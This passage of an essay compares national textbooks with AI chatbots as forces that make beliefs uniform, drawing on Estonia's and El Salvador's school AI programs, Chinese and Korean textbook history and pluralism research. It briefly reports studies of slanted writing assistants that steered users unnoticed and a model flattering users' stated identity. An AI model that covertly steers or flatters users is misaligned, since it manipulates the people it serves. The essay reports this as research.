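| Exams | Students must learn the content | None | Slightly less |
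| Hours and years | Some years of lessons | Possibly a lifetime | Possibly more |
| Age | School years | Any age | Unclear |
| Teacher in between | Yes | Usually not | Probably more |
| Fit to the user | Same pages for all | Replies vary | Less, mostly in form |
| Visibility to critics | Anyone can read it | Conversations are private | More |
| Speed of revision | Years | Days | More |

Some features matter more than others, so counting the rows would be misleading. Compulsion probably matters most, since a required textbook also reaches students who would never have chosen it. Suppose a chatbot persuades 15% of the users who don't already hold a particular view, which is about the rate for Jakesch and colleagues' slanted writing assistant. If only half the population ever discusses the subject with it, the persuasion rate for everyone is 7.5%, slightly below the median of 8% for China's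 new textbooks. But compulsion can also provoke resistance, as it did among German Americans and in Indonesia, and people have less to resist when they choose to use an app.

People can easily switch to a competitor's chatbot, but switching may not change much. Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models mostly make the same arguments.

Chatbot users aren't examined on what a model tells them, but this is weaker reassurance about its influence on their values, because exam stakes seemed to matter in Taiwan and made little difference in China. Users also rehearse a model's content when they hand it in or send it under their own name.

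Exposure to a chatbot could last longer than exposure to a school curriculum. Someone who uses a chatbot for 15 minutes a day would spend over 900 hours with it in ten years, close to the 1,000 hours of religious instruction that West German students received. But those lessons were all about religion, while much of the chatbot time may be spent on tasks like spreadsheets and recipes. The curriculum studies also gave no sign that more hours meant larger effects.

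Many users are of school age. By early 2024, 90% of Estonian upper secondary students had used AI for learning, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. OpenAI (2026) reports that about 43% of ChatGPT use by people aged 18 to 24 in Singapore is for learning. The rest could include work, entertainment and personal advice, and students rarely use textbooks for those things. It is still unclear whether young people are easier to influence, and most of the AI experiments recruited adults.

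A textbook usually reaches students through a teacher, who skips some parts and adds others. Teachers do this differently, so lessons vary more than books do. Chatbot users get the content directly, which probably makes uniformity more likely, although a teacher can also enforce an official line that students would have ignored if they had only read it.

Tailoring replies to each user should reduce uniformity, and the advice people wrote in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did not become detectably more alike. But models vary more in wording than in the points they make, so two users may get the same advice in different words.

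Critics can examine a textbook more easily than a chatbot. Goldstein could compare the Texas and California editions side by side. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question many times, but parents do not see what it tells their children, so they have less chance to object.

Schools replace textbooks slowly, so students can learn from different versions at the same time. Chinese students who started high school a year apart learned from different politics books, and American schools may use a book for a decade. An AI provider can remove this source of variety by changing its model for all its users in a few days. It can therefore correct an error quickly, or introduce a slant before anyone notices.

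### Does the publishers' cost argument carry over?

The cost of producing separate editions helps keep American textbooks alike, but separate versions of an AI model can cost much less. Estonia's national program, AI Leap, has its own version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI built with researchers at the University of Tartu. The pilot year covered about 20,000 students and cost €4 million, or €200 per student, according to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants. Texas, which is large enough to get its own textbook editions, has 250 times as many students as the pilot.

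When a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the ordinary ChatGPT writes one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The app also keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

But these changes affect how the app teaches, while the underlying model still comes from the same company's general training. Repeating that training for one country would cost far more than adapting the app. According to AI Leap, the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu, which assessed the program's risks in the first half of 2026, warned that the app may not be grounded well enough in the Estonian curriculum and culture. Someone also has to test each version, and in Estonia local researchers did much of that work.

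Apart from cost, a provider with customers in every party and many countries has a commercial reason to make one cautious product that offends none of them, much as a publisher leaves out of its national edition whatever one large state bans. A publisher can avoid a subject by dropping a chapter, but users choose the subject with a chatbot, so the chatbot's caution has to take the form of refusals or noncommittal answers.

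The models in Kim and colleagues' comparison took a strong side somewhat less often than the human writers did. This is a little evidence that models answer cautiously, but the study did not test whether commercial caution explains the difference.

Regional versions may also be harder to keep apart for a chatbot than for a textbook. Few people in California will ever see the Texas edition of a history book, but anyone can post a chatbot's answer online. A provider whose Texas version contradicts its California version on abortion would probably have to defend both, so it may prefer one noncommittal answer even if a second version costs almost nothing.

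### What sharing and learning do to variety

Textbooks most clearly lack two features of AI models: fit to the individual user and fast revision. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models mathematically how these features affect people's writing over time. In the model, the outcome depends on whether everyone shares one assistant or has a personalized one, and on whether the assistant learns from the people it influences.

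The model treats a writer's style as a set of proportions, such as how often the writer uses "but" rather than "however". Let p be the writer's current style, r the style the writer prefers and q the assistant's style. After each round of use, the writer's new style is

(1 − α)p + α[(1 − λ)r + λq].

The expression in square brackets is the style the writer is moving toward. λ measures the pull of the assistant, from 0, where the writer aims for their own preferred style, to 1, where they aim for the assistant's. α is the fraction of the distance to the target style that the writer covers in each round.

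Suppose a writer prefers "but" 80% of the time, the assistant uses it 10% of the time, and λ is 0.5. The writer's use of "but" then gradually approaches 45%, halfway between the two. With α at 0.2, it falls to 73% after one round and 67.4% after two. With a larger α, it would approach the same 45% faster.

A second writer prefers "but" only 20% of the time. The table shows how often each writer ends up using "but" with three kinds of assistant.

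| | First writer | Second writer | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred style, without an assistant | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 50% |
| Shared assistant that never changes | 45% | 15% | 30 points | 30% |
| Shared assistant that learns from both writers | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 50% |
| Personalized assistants | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 points | 50% |

A shared assistant halves the gap between writers whether or not it learns from them. Learning changes only the point they move toward, because the assistant ends up at their average of 50% instead of staying at its original 10%.

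In the last row, each assistant gives a weight of two-thirds to its own user's writing and one-third to the average of both writers. The first writer's assistant settles at 65%, because two-thirds of 72.5 plus one-third of 50 is 65. The writer then settles halfway between 80% and 65%, which is 72.5%. In general, a shared assistant leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the original gap. If ρ is the weight on the user's own writing, personalized assistants leave

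(1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ).

With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 2/3, that is three-quarters.

An edition of a textbook is like the assistant that never changes. A new edition can shift the norm, but boards and ministries decide how, not students. A general chatbot is more like the shared assistant that learns, if its developer trains later versions on text that people wrote with earlier ones. It also partly resembles the personalized assistant when it adapts to each user. Estonia's app is more like a textbook in this respect because the country does not let OpenAI train on students' conversations.

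The majority determines the norm for an assistant that learns from its users, though such an assistant may sound fairer than one that a company sets. If nine in ten users are like the first writer, the shared assistant's use of "but" settles at 74%. The majority's use then falls from 80% to 77%, while the minority's rises from 20% to 47%. Estonia gives up little influence by keeping its students' conversations out of training, because 20,000 students are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

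Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers who differed in how strongly the assistant influenced them. On a measure that is 0 when everyone writes identically, variety started at about 0.175. It fell to 0.057 when the assistants learned only from the whole population, and to 0.171 when each learned only from its own user. A shared assistant that learned left less variety than one that never changed, probably because a fixed norm can be far from the average writer and so draw the people who conform most away from everyone else. When Abdulhai and colleagues gave people a model to write with, the heavy users' essays similarly formed a separate cluster.

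With personalized assistants, variety fell at first and then partly recovered, because all the assistants began with the same style and took time to adapt. A short study of a new personalized assistant could therefore overstate the lasting loss of variety.

The numbers in these simulations are illustrations, not estimates from real users, and Thejaswi and colleagues apply their model only to style. The model is hard to extend to values because it assumes that a writer's preferred style never changes. In the model, people who stopped using the assistant would drift back to their earlier style. The usual worry about a national textbook is that it changes what students prefer, so they would not drift back after leaving school.

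**How far people would choose to conform.** In a second part of the study, writers choose λ for themselves. They benefit from clear, standard prose, lose something by giving up their own voice, and enjoy being distinct from one another. Let b, c and θ be how much these three things matter, and suppose they matter equally to every writer. If b is more than twice θ, each writer chooses

λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c),

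while the best choice for the writers as a group is

λ = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c).

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers go two-thirds of the way to the assistant's style, though halfway would be better for all of them. Each writer ignores that conforming also makes the others less distinctive. If θ is 0, nobody cares about being distinct and the two formulas agree, so convergence does no harm.

This is the reverse of the argument for a common curriculum, which says that families do too little to create a shared culture because most of the benefit goes to others. Both arguments can be right, since people may want a common language and still enjoy authors who sound different from one another. The result also depends on the writers' styles differing from the assistant's in unrelated ways. Thejaswi and colleagues show that if two writers have similar quirks, the second can become more distinctive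 when the first adopts the assistant's style.

### Estonia's national program

When a government supplies a model to all its schools, several differences in the first table shrink. Students use the model with a teacher and on a timetable, and they cannot easily choose another one for schoolwork.

AI Leap gave all 154 of Estonia's upper secondary schools access from the start. The state pays half the cost and private partners pay the rest. The program's teachers, about 4,900 in all, get premium versions of both ChatGPT and Gemini, so only the student app depends on a single provider. OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on student data and to store it in approved data centers, according to The Innovator. The program says it will negotiate with any European developer whose model meets its criteria.

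Estonia has more control over how the app teaches than over what it says about contested subjects. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behavior, such as whether it asks students to explain their reasoning, and the developers adjust the app when it falls short. A textbook board would normally review the content too. The University of Tartu's assessment lists "value drift" among 12 risks, meaning that an app controlled by an outside company may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The assessors did not find the app doing this.

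So far, not every student with access to the shared app uses it. Students got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 of the 20,000 students in the program had activated accounts. Just under half of those used the app each week, which is less than a fifth of all students in the program. In May, OpenAI said it had reached over 20,000 students in Estonia, but this is probably the number with access.

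Use also depends on the school. The program lets teachers and students decide how to use the app, and principals are responsible for the results (Euronews, 2026). A participant in AI Leap's student program interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools and was most surprised by how much the schools differed. At some, people did not know how to create an account, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026). Five schools can't represent the country, but these findings fit the low number of active users.

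The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI, with results due by the end of 2026. The researchers are looking at students' chats, test results, motivation, persistence and study habits. Adding a values questionnaire would let them check for the drift that the risk assessment describes. They could also compare how much students' answers vary with and without the app, a kind of comparison that almost no curriculum study has made.

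The trial may be hard to repeat later, because fewer students will be without access. The original plan was to add 38,000 students in September 2026, including those at vocational schools, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025). The program's head, Ivo Visak, says younger students already use AI on a massive scale outside the program (Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026)).

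### El Salvador's plan for a million students

El Salvador's plan is much larger. xAI (2025) announced in December that it would bring its Grok model to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. It promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adjusts to each student's pace and preferences.

By September 2026 the government's AI program was running in more than 1,000 schools, according to *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (El Salvador in English, 2026). The program uses Grok as well as tools from Kira Learning and a company called I Hate Flying Bugs (*How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*, El Salvador in English, 2026). Students may get more variety than the original announcement suggested, though separate tools can still run on similar models.

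El Salvador's government reports that the 1,198 students in a pilot across 171 schools scored about as well in reading, mathematics and science as the average student in Germany or Sweden. That is about seven students per school, so the results depend heavily on how the schools and students were chosen. President Nayib Bukele has said that the results don't represent the whole country (Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*) and that AI tutors were not the only cause. The schools also got new materials, better infrastructure and more support for teachers. The wider reform began with ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). The test scores also don't measure students' values.

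Teachers will also use xAI's technology to plan lessons and grade work, according to Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan*. Grading could make students' views more uniform than tutoring does, because a student can ignore a tutor's opinion but has a reason to write whatever earns a good mark. If an AI grader favors common arguments, as the evaluators in Kim and colleagues' study did, it would bring back the exam pressure that ordinary chatbots don't create. A teacher who checks the grades could limit this.

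### One provider in many countries

OpenAI has a program for governments called Education for Countries. Its first members were Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates, Trinidad and Tobago, and an Italian university body. Singapore joined in May 2026. According to OpenAI, over a million students in Jordan have used an AI assistant called Siraj. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each.

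These figures show how widely people use the tools but don't measure how much they rely on them. A student who tried Siraj once probably counts the same as one who uses it every evening. The members' arrangements also differ. Singapore's education ministry is trying tools from several companies, and Kazakhstan's figures cover educators, who may pass on only part of what a model tells them.

In Slovakia, an education ministry team used OpenAI's agents to draft new professional standards for teachers. A model that helps write such standards can influence every classroom, even if no student uses a chatbot. The ministry can still change the draft, but people who revise a text tend to keep much of its structure.

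OpenAI also has a role in judging the results. Countries in its program measure learning with its tools, and it is funding Ukraine's first national study of AI in schools (Компьютерное Обозрение's *OpenAI профінансує перше дослідження AI в українських школах*). If a textbook publisher paid for the main study of its own book, people would question the study's independence. University researchers can reduce this problem, as they may in Estonia, especially if they choose which outcomes to measure and can publish unfavorable results.

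National textbooks mostly made people within a country or region more alike, and sometimes made them less like their neighbors. A single AI provider serving schools in Estonia, Jordan and Kazakhstan could instead make students in different countries more alike. Each government might see only a modest change in its own schools, and an evaluation that covers one country at a time would miss the convergence between countries.

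## Do more suppliers and more choice protect variety?

A country that doesn't want everyone to learn from one source can bring in more suppliers, let groups run their own schools or AI models, or let teachers and users adapt the material they get. School systems have tried all three. Separate schooling has the best record of keeping beliefs varied, but it can also keep people apart. Most of the other evidence is about textbooks and models' answers, not the beliefs of the people who read them.

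| Safeguard | Evidence that it kept students' beliefs varied | Evidence that it keeps AI users' beliefs varied |
|---|---|---|
| More suppliers | None | None |
| Separate schools or models | Moderate | Weak, from one short experiment |
| Local choice or steerable models | Weak, and partly unfavorable | None |

### China's competing textbooks

In 1986 the Chinese government stopped writing textbooks itself and let publishers produce competing editions. By 2003 more than 30 publishers could do so, and public schools in the same city could choose different books, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Textbooks Get a Few Shades Redder*. In September 2017, new books written by the education ministry began to replace the competing editions in Chinese language, history and politics.

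Competition always had limits. Xu (2025), in *A Historical Review of Chinese History Textbooks since 1949*, compared eleven editions and found that all defended Communist Party rule and promoted socialist ideology and patriotism. Xu attributes this to the ministry's continuous control over textbook review. Most of the eleven were successive editions from the state's own publisher, so they are better evidence of continuity over time than of how much rival books differed.

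Politics, the subject closest to official ideology, had hardly any competition between textbooks. Cantoni and colleagues note that, both before and after the reform they studied, every province except Shanghai shared the same high school politics books. The best evidence on Chinese students' beliefs therefore comes from a subject with a single supplier, so it can't show whether rival books would have kept those beliefs more varied.

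The unified history books give less space to the Party's failures. A full page on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign to industrialize, became one sentence, and a chapter on the Cultural Revolution shrank to two pages. With only one edition, cuts like these reach every student. Sixth Tone reports that current rules also require authors and editors to "hold a firm political stance" in line with the Party's. Allowing rival publishers again would therefore not be enough to restore a variety of views.

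### South Korea's state history textbook

*History and the State* (Hwang, 2017) reports that the South Korean government produced the country's only history textbook from 1973 until 2009, when it switched to approving private ones. In October 2015, President Park Geun-hye's government announced that it would replace all eight private books with one of its own. Park thought the private books leaned left. Opponents saw the plan as a return to the dictatorship of the 1970s, and all the major newspapers, which seldom agree, came out against it.

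Schools were eventually able to refuse the state's book. Only one of 5,566 middle and high schools adopted it, and a lawsuit by parents temporarily stopped that school from using it, according to History News Network's *South Korea’s New Leader Abolishes State-Issued History Textbooks*. Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, scrapped the book in May 2017.

Competition survived in South Korea, where schools, parents, newspapers and voters could all obstruct the government's plan. It ended in China, even though China had more than 30 textbook publishers and South Korea had only eight private history books. The number of publishers therefore doesn't explain the difference.

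South Korea kept several textbook suppliers, but so few students used the state's book that nobody could measure how it would have affected their beliefs. The refusal to use it was also not entirely voluntary. Hwang reports that protesters demonstrated on the grounds of the one school that wanted the book and tried to break into the principal's office.

### More AI providers

AI users already have several providers to choose from. Sensor Tower's user counts imply that if each person used only one chatbot, two random people would have different providers about 70% of the time. But Graphite estimates that ChatGPT has 81% of sessions, in which case two random sessions would involve different providers only about a third of the time.

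The variety people get also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose models from different providers disagree on 10% of contested questions, and each model gives all its users the same answer. With the 70% figure, two random users would get different answers 7% of the time. Splitting the market among thousands of tiny providers would raise this only to 10%. Keeping today's providers but having their models disagree on half the questions would raise it to 35%.

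In practice, many models lean the same way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The people chose among several answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations. The answers differed along two scales that researchers use to compare values across countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

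People's preferences varied widely within every country, but almost all of the models' English answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range. On at least one scale, the other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional or more concerned with security than any of the 21 models typically gave.

Some of the variation among people is noise. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, and only some of these concerned a given scale, so a person's score on that scale probably comes from about seven choices. Even people with identical tastes would have scored differently. But noise can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

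### Why competitors can end up alike

A shared standard can make AI models similar even if their developers work in different ways. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers compete on a public ranking. Each developer decides how much to invest in each ability, trying to beat its rivals as often as possible without spending too much.

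In one example, two developers' models are ranked on two abilities, say math (65% of the ranking) and writing (35%). Each developer can spend money on two things, say data and experts. For the first developer, experts mostly improve math and data mostly improves writing. For the second, it is the other way around. The first therefore spends everything on experts and the second spends everything on data, but both do so to improve math. The cosine similarity between their models' abilities is 0.99999. Publishers with quite different authors can end up with similar books in the same way if they all have to satisfy one ministry.

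Developers with different strengths may instead specialize. In another example, each developer is four times as productive as its rival at improving one ability, and each invests only in its own strength. Raman and colleagues also looked at data from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Developers improved most where they lagged behind competitors but kept some of their strengths, and usage spread across more developers. This is encouraging for variety in abilities such as coding, but models with different strengths can still express the same values.

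More providers may help users most when the providers' biases differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study a mathematical model in which companies try to steer users, and each user picks the most helpful company. To see the idea, suppose a patient wants the drug that works best, and write u for the patient's benefit. One company's interest is u + b, where b is the extra profit it makes if the patient chooses its drug. A rival with the opposite bias has the interest u − b. The average of the two is

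½(u + b) + ½(u − b) = u,

which is exactly the patient's own interest. Collina and colleagues prove that when users' interests are combinations of the companies' interests in this way, competition makes the companies about as helpful as an unbiased adviser who knows only what all of them know. If both companies profit from the same drug, every weighted average of their interests still contains the bias, and the guarantee no longer applies.

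They also tested whether existing models' biases differ enough, using survey data on the opinions of demographic groups. Combinations of models matched the groups' views well, and the match improved as the researchers added models, though some groups were harder to match than others. These results seem more favorable to competition than those of Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because survey questions bring out differences that models don't show in open-ended answers. But the mathematical model assumes that users' goals are fixed, so it can show that people with different goals get good advice but not that their goals will stay different.

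### Separate schools

A group can leave a common system instead of adding suppliers to it. Conservative Christian publishers in the United States sell books that differ clearly from public school textbooks, but researchers who compared the books did not measure their effect on students. The evidence on beliefs is better in Indonesia, where people who grew up while Islamic schools expanded alongside Suharto's secular ones became more religious. The extra schooling may explain part of this change, so it is only moderate evidence that separate schools can preserve differences in belief.

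With more choice, though, each group may see little of the country's variety. Suppose half of a country's students hold some view. If every school has the same mix of students, two students picked at random from the same school disagree 50% of the time. Now suppose the country splits into two school systems, with 90% of students holding the view in one and 10% in the other. Two students from the whole country still disagree 50% of the time, but two from the same system disagree only 18% of the time. A national survey would show no loss of variety, even though most students would rarely meet a classmate who disagreed with them.

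China has been closing off this kind of exit for ethnic minorities. Schools in Inner Mongolia used to have textbooks in minority languages but must now use the central government's books, according to Xu. Officials also planned to switch graduation exams in the affected subjects to Mandarin, starting in 2023 for junior high school and 2025 for senior high school. The policy will probably spread Mandarin, but its effect on identity is harder to predict, since the American ban on German seems to have strengthened the identity it was meant to weaken.

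### National and community models

Some governments are funding their own models. *GYROval* (2026), which tests models' cultural values, describes these "sovereign" models as a response to the risk of relying on systems that reflect foreign norms.

A model's origin does make some difference. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites studies in which American companies' models matched American values better than other countries' values, and others that found cultural differences between American and Chinese models. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed data that reflected specifically American views from the training set for DeepSeek-V2, which then did worse on tests of how well it matched American views.

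But a national model doesn't always fit its country better than a foreign one. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o matched or beat models such as South Korea's HyperClovaX at giving answers that suited local norms. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) is more favorable to local development and reports that models from China and the United Arab Emirates improved more than other models when researchers asked about culture in Chinese or Arabic. Both studies measure knowledge of a culture more than agreement with its values. A model can correctly identify which gifts are taboo in Thailand and still give Thai users the same career advice it gives everyone else.

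Models with truly different values could keep people different, as two models that reasoned from opposing moral principles did in a short experiment by Lyu and colleagues. National models might similarly preserve differences between countries, but the researchers designed the two models in their experiment to disagree.

But a national model could reduce variety within a country. If citizens give up several foreign chatbots for one state-backed model, they may become less like people abroad and more like one another, as happened with the Southern states' approved textbooks. A government that wants variety at home should therefore add its model to the market without excluding the others.

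Smaller communities, such as churches or minority-language groups, could adapt open-weight models instead of building their own from nothing. Developers publish the internal numbers of these models so that anyone can run and retrain them. A developer can suddenly change a chatbot it runs itself, but not a copy of a model that a community has downloaded. However, communities that adapt the same model still share its general training, which may limit how different their versions become.

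### Local boards and teachers

Letting schools choose their textbooks doesn't ensure they choose different ones. In 2001 Japan's government approved a history book that critics said glossed over the country's wartime aggression. Education Week reported that all but 10 of the 542 public school districts said they would not use it.

South Korean schools made a similar choice more recently. The authorities approved high school history books from nine private publishers in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't approves new secondary school history textbooks* (2024). One of the books drew criticism for defending Koreans who had collaborated with Japanese colonial rule. Only 2 of 2,098 high schools chose it, and one of its writers taught at one of those two schools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *School Adopting Textbook Controversial for 'Pro-Japanese Collaboration' Defense*.

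The education ministry later revoked the book's approval because the publisher didn't qualify. Publishers must have recently published a book on the subject, but this one had put a new cover on a 2007 workbook, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean History Textbook Accused of "Glorifying Pro-Japanese Collaborators" Has Approval Revoked*.

In both countries, local choice kept an unpopular book out of almost every classroom, and that book was also the most distinctive one. Keeping it out may have been good for students if it was misleading. But letting people refuse a book protects the majority's view better than a minority's, unless the minority controls some schools of its own.

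Teachers could restore some variety by adding to a set text or disagreeing with it. Xu explains why this is difficult in China. An edition introduced in the 2000s gave firm conclusions but few facts, so teachers wanted to add detail but had to avoid any that might lead students to other conclusions. For example, the book presented the Boxers, a movement of around 1900, as peasants resisting foreign invaders. It left out that the Boxers had first wanted to overthrow China's Manchu rulers, which would have contradicted the account of ethnic groups united against foreigners.

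Ye (2022), in *The Return of "One Guideline, One Textbook" Policy*, used interviews and observation to study how 27 Chinese teachers worked with moral education textbooks. Such research can show how teachers adapt a textbook, but researchers would need to survey the students to learn whether these adaptations keep their beliefs varied.

Cantoni and colleagues offer indirect evidence that teachers don't cancel out a textbook's message. China's reform was also meant to change how teachers taught, and although that part is widely thought to have failed, students' attitudes still moved toward those in the new books. However, the study estimated an average effect across many classrooms. Some teachers may have weakened the message while others strengthened it, which would have kept students' attitudes more varied than if the books had been the only influence.

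### Models that communities can steer

AI developers could let communities adjust a model, much as a teacher adapts a book. To do this, they need to know what different people want. Developers usually learn this by asking raters to choose among answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that raters can't express a preference for a kind of answer they aren't shown, just as a Japanese school board can't choose a book that hasn't been approved. If someone writes about a bereavement and every answer is secular, raters who would prefer a religious one can't say so.

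When the researchers had models write four separate answers to each request, the set included an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time, and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time. When they instead asked for all four answers at once and said the answers should "represent diverse values", those shares rose to 60% and 53%. Adding more randomness to the models' choice of words did not reliably help.

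Zhang and colleagues next tried to train two of Meta's Llama models toward each end of the two value scales. They used an AI judge to compare the retrained models' answers with those of the original models.

| Source of the answers used for training | How often the judge preferred the retrained model |
|---|---|
| One model, separate answers | Close to half the time |
| 21 models, separate answers | Close to half the time |
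| One model, asked for diverse values | About 70–90% |

The same AI judge also picked the preferred answers for training, so the models may partly have learned that judge's idea of what counts as traditional or secular. Comparing the rows is still informative because they all used the same judge. Asking one model for variety worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people gave their preferences, so developers can see where people disagree.

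The dataset will protect variety only if developers preserve the disagreement in it. Suppose 60% of people would give a bereaved user a secular answer and 40% a religious one. A developer that trains a single model to give the most popular answer will still give everyone the secular one. To serve both groups, the developer would have to train separate versions or let users choose.

Users can also steer a model through their prompts. *GYROval* reports that models' scores on cultural values could shift by more than 20% of the scale when researchers changed the language, topic or role in a prompt. But the models' ranking stayed the same, so the choice of model still matters.

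### Does personalization flatter or isolate people?

A model that adapts to its users may give them what it predicts people like them want. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that one model adjusted its answers to the country users said they came from, whatever language they wrote in. The paper calls this "sycophancy to stated identity". A Brazilian who prizes independence might get advice meant for a typical Brazilian. This could keep countries different while making people within each country more alike. Letting users state their own values would partly avoid this problem, but it could also shield them from good objections.

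There is less evidence that personalization isolates people. Even the flattering model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought users closer together, though the conversations were short and the model had not built up years of memory about each user. Thejaswi and colleagues find that personalized assistants preserve more variety than shared ones, but their evidence comes only from a mathematical model of writing style.

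Personalization may be riskier when there is only one provider. Collina and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a single adviser who can speak to people privately can exploit each of them in a different way. In their own model, competition prevents this because users can leave for a more helpful provider. That protection depends on people noticing when an AI steers them, and most participants in the experiments with slanted writing assistants did not notice.

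## Do rules for balance and openness protect variety?

A country can regulate how a common source treats disputes, or open it to outside review, instead of adding more sources. Such rules can change what a textbook or model contains. There is much less evidence that they keep people's beliefs varied, and balanced material may even make those beliefs more alike.

### Germany's rule for teaching disputes

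In 1976, conservative and left-wing specialists in civic education met in the German town of Beutelsbach after years of bitter argument about what schools should teach. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, wrote up three principles on which they seemed to agree. He put a question mark in the title of his summary, which Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (2016), Germany's federal agency for civic education, later reprinted. German civics teachers have since widely accepted the principles, now known as the Beutelsbach Consensus:

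1. Teachers must not overwhelm students by pushing them into an opinion before they can form their own judgment.
2. Teachers must present as disputed whatever scholars or politicians dispute.
3. Teachers should help students work out their own interests in a political situation and how to act on them.

Wide acceptance of the principles doesn't show that teachers follow them. The Luxembourg magazine forum.lu (2017) asked how far the principles had become part of teaching in that country's schools. It is also unclear whether students taught this way end up with more varied views, because evidence is hard to find.

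A balanced lesson can add variety within like-minded communities while making the communities more alike. Suppose the lesson leads 10% of the students on each side of a question to switch sides. In a school where 90% hold some view, the share falls to 82%, and the chance that two random students disagree rises from 18% to 30%. In a school where only 10% hold the view, the share rises to 18%, with the same rise in disagreement. But the gap between the schools shrinks from 80 percentage points to 64.

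Someone also has to decide what counts as disputed. German teachers have had to consider whether the second principle covers climate change denial, which some politicians defend but climate scientists reject. A rule for balance can also distort a subject, as Texas's requirement for both positives and negatives did with the Harlem Renaissance.

### Models that set out several answers

Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to make AI models serve people with different values. One of their goals, Overton pluralism, is for a model to set out the range of reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. This closely resembles the second Beutelsbach principle. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate.

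*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging such answers by two measures. Let H be the set of views that people support or consider defensible, and M the set of views in the model's answer. Then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

Suppose people consider five views on lowering the voting age defensible. The table shows how three answers would score.

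| The model's answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| One popular view | 20% | 100% |
| Four views, three of them defensible | 60% | 75% |
| Twenty views, including all five defensible ones | 100% | 25% |

A poor answer can get a perfect score on either measure, so researchers need both. The scores also depend on who chose the five views. If a religious community added two more, coverage in the second row would fall from 60% to 43% for the same answer. The paper suggests using a separate reference set for each group, which would at least make this dependence visible.

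*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a simpler method, labeling each answer to a yes-or-no question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". This shows whether both sides appear, but an answer could count as "both" even if it gives three paragraphs to one side and half a sentence to the other.

Covering many views is different from being neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between how many viewpoints models covered and how politically neutral they were. A cautious, middle-of-the-road answer may offend nobody but leave out most of what people think. The correlation is a reason not to use neutrality as a measure of variety, though it doesn't prove that making a model more neutral narrows its answers.

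Another test is whether a model will argue for a view when asked. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited leaned left and liberal by default. Most also would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. But they would argue for more extreme left-liberal views. A student who wanted the best case for each side would therefore get more help with some sides than others.

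Even a model that did well on all these tests could make what people read more alike. If it gives every user the same three arguments about the voting age, each user sees a range of arguments, but the range is the same for everyone. A balanced national textbook likewise gives every student the same range of arguments.

Balanced answers could also bring people's views closer together, as opposing arguments seemed to do in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. That may improve their decisions, but it isn't evidence that balance preserves differences.

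Balanced answers also do little to satisfy the first Beutelsbach principle if the model influences people in other ways. A model could list every side when a student asks a direct question but favor one side when it finishes the student's sentences. Jakesch and colleagues' slanted assistants favored one side in this way, and few people noticed.

### What the European Court of Human Rights decided

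Article 2 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights limits what public schools may do. It requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in any role they take on in education.

In *Kjeldsen* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by Danish parents about compulsory sex education, which a 1970 law had made part of other school subjects. The court held that states may set the curriculum and that parents can't veto every lesson with moral or religious implications. But schools must convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and the state must not aim to indoctrinate.

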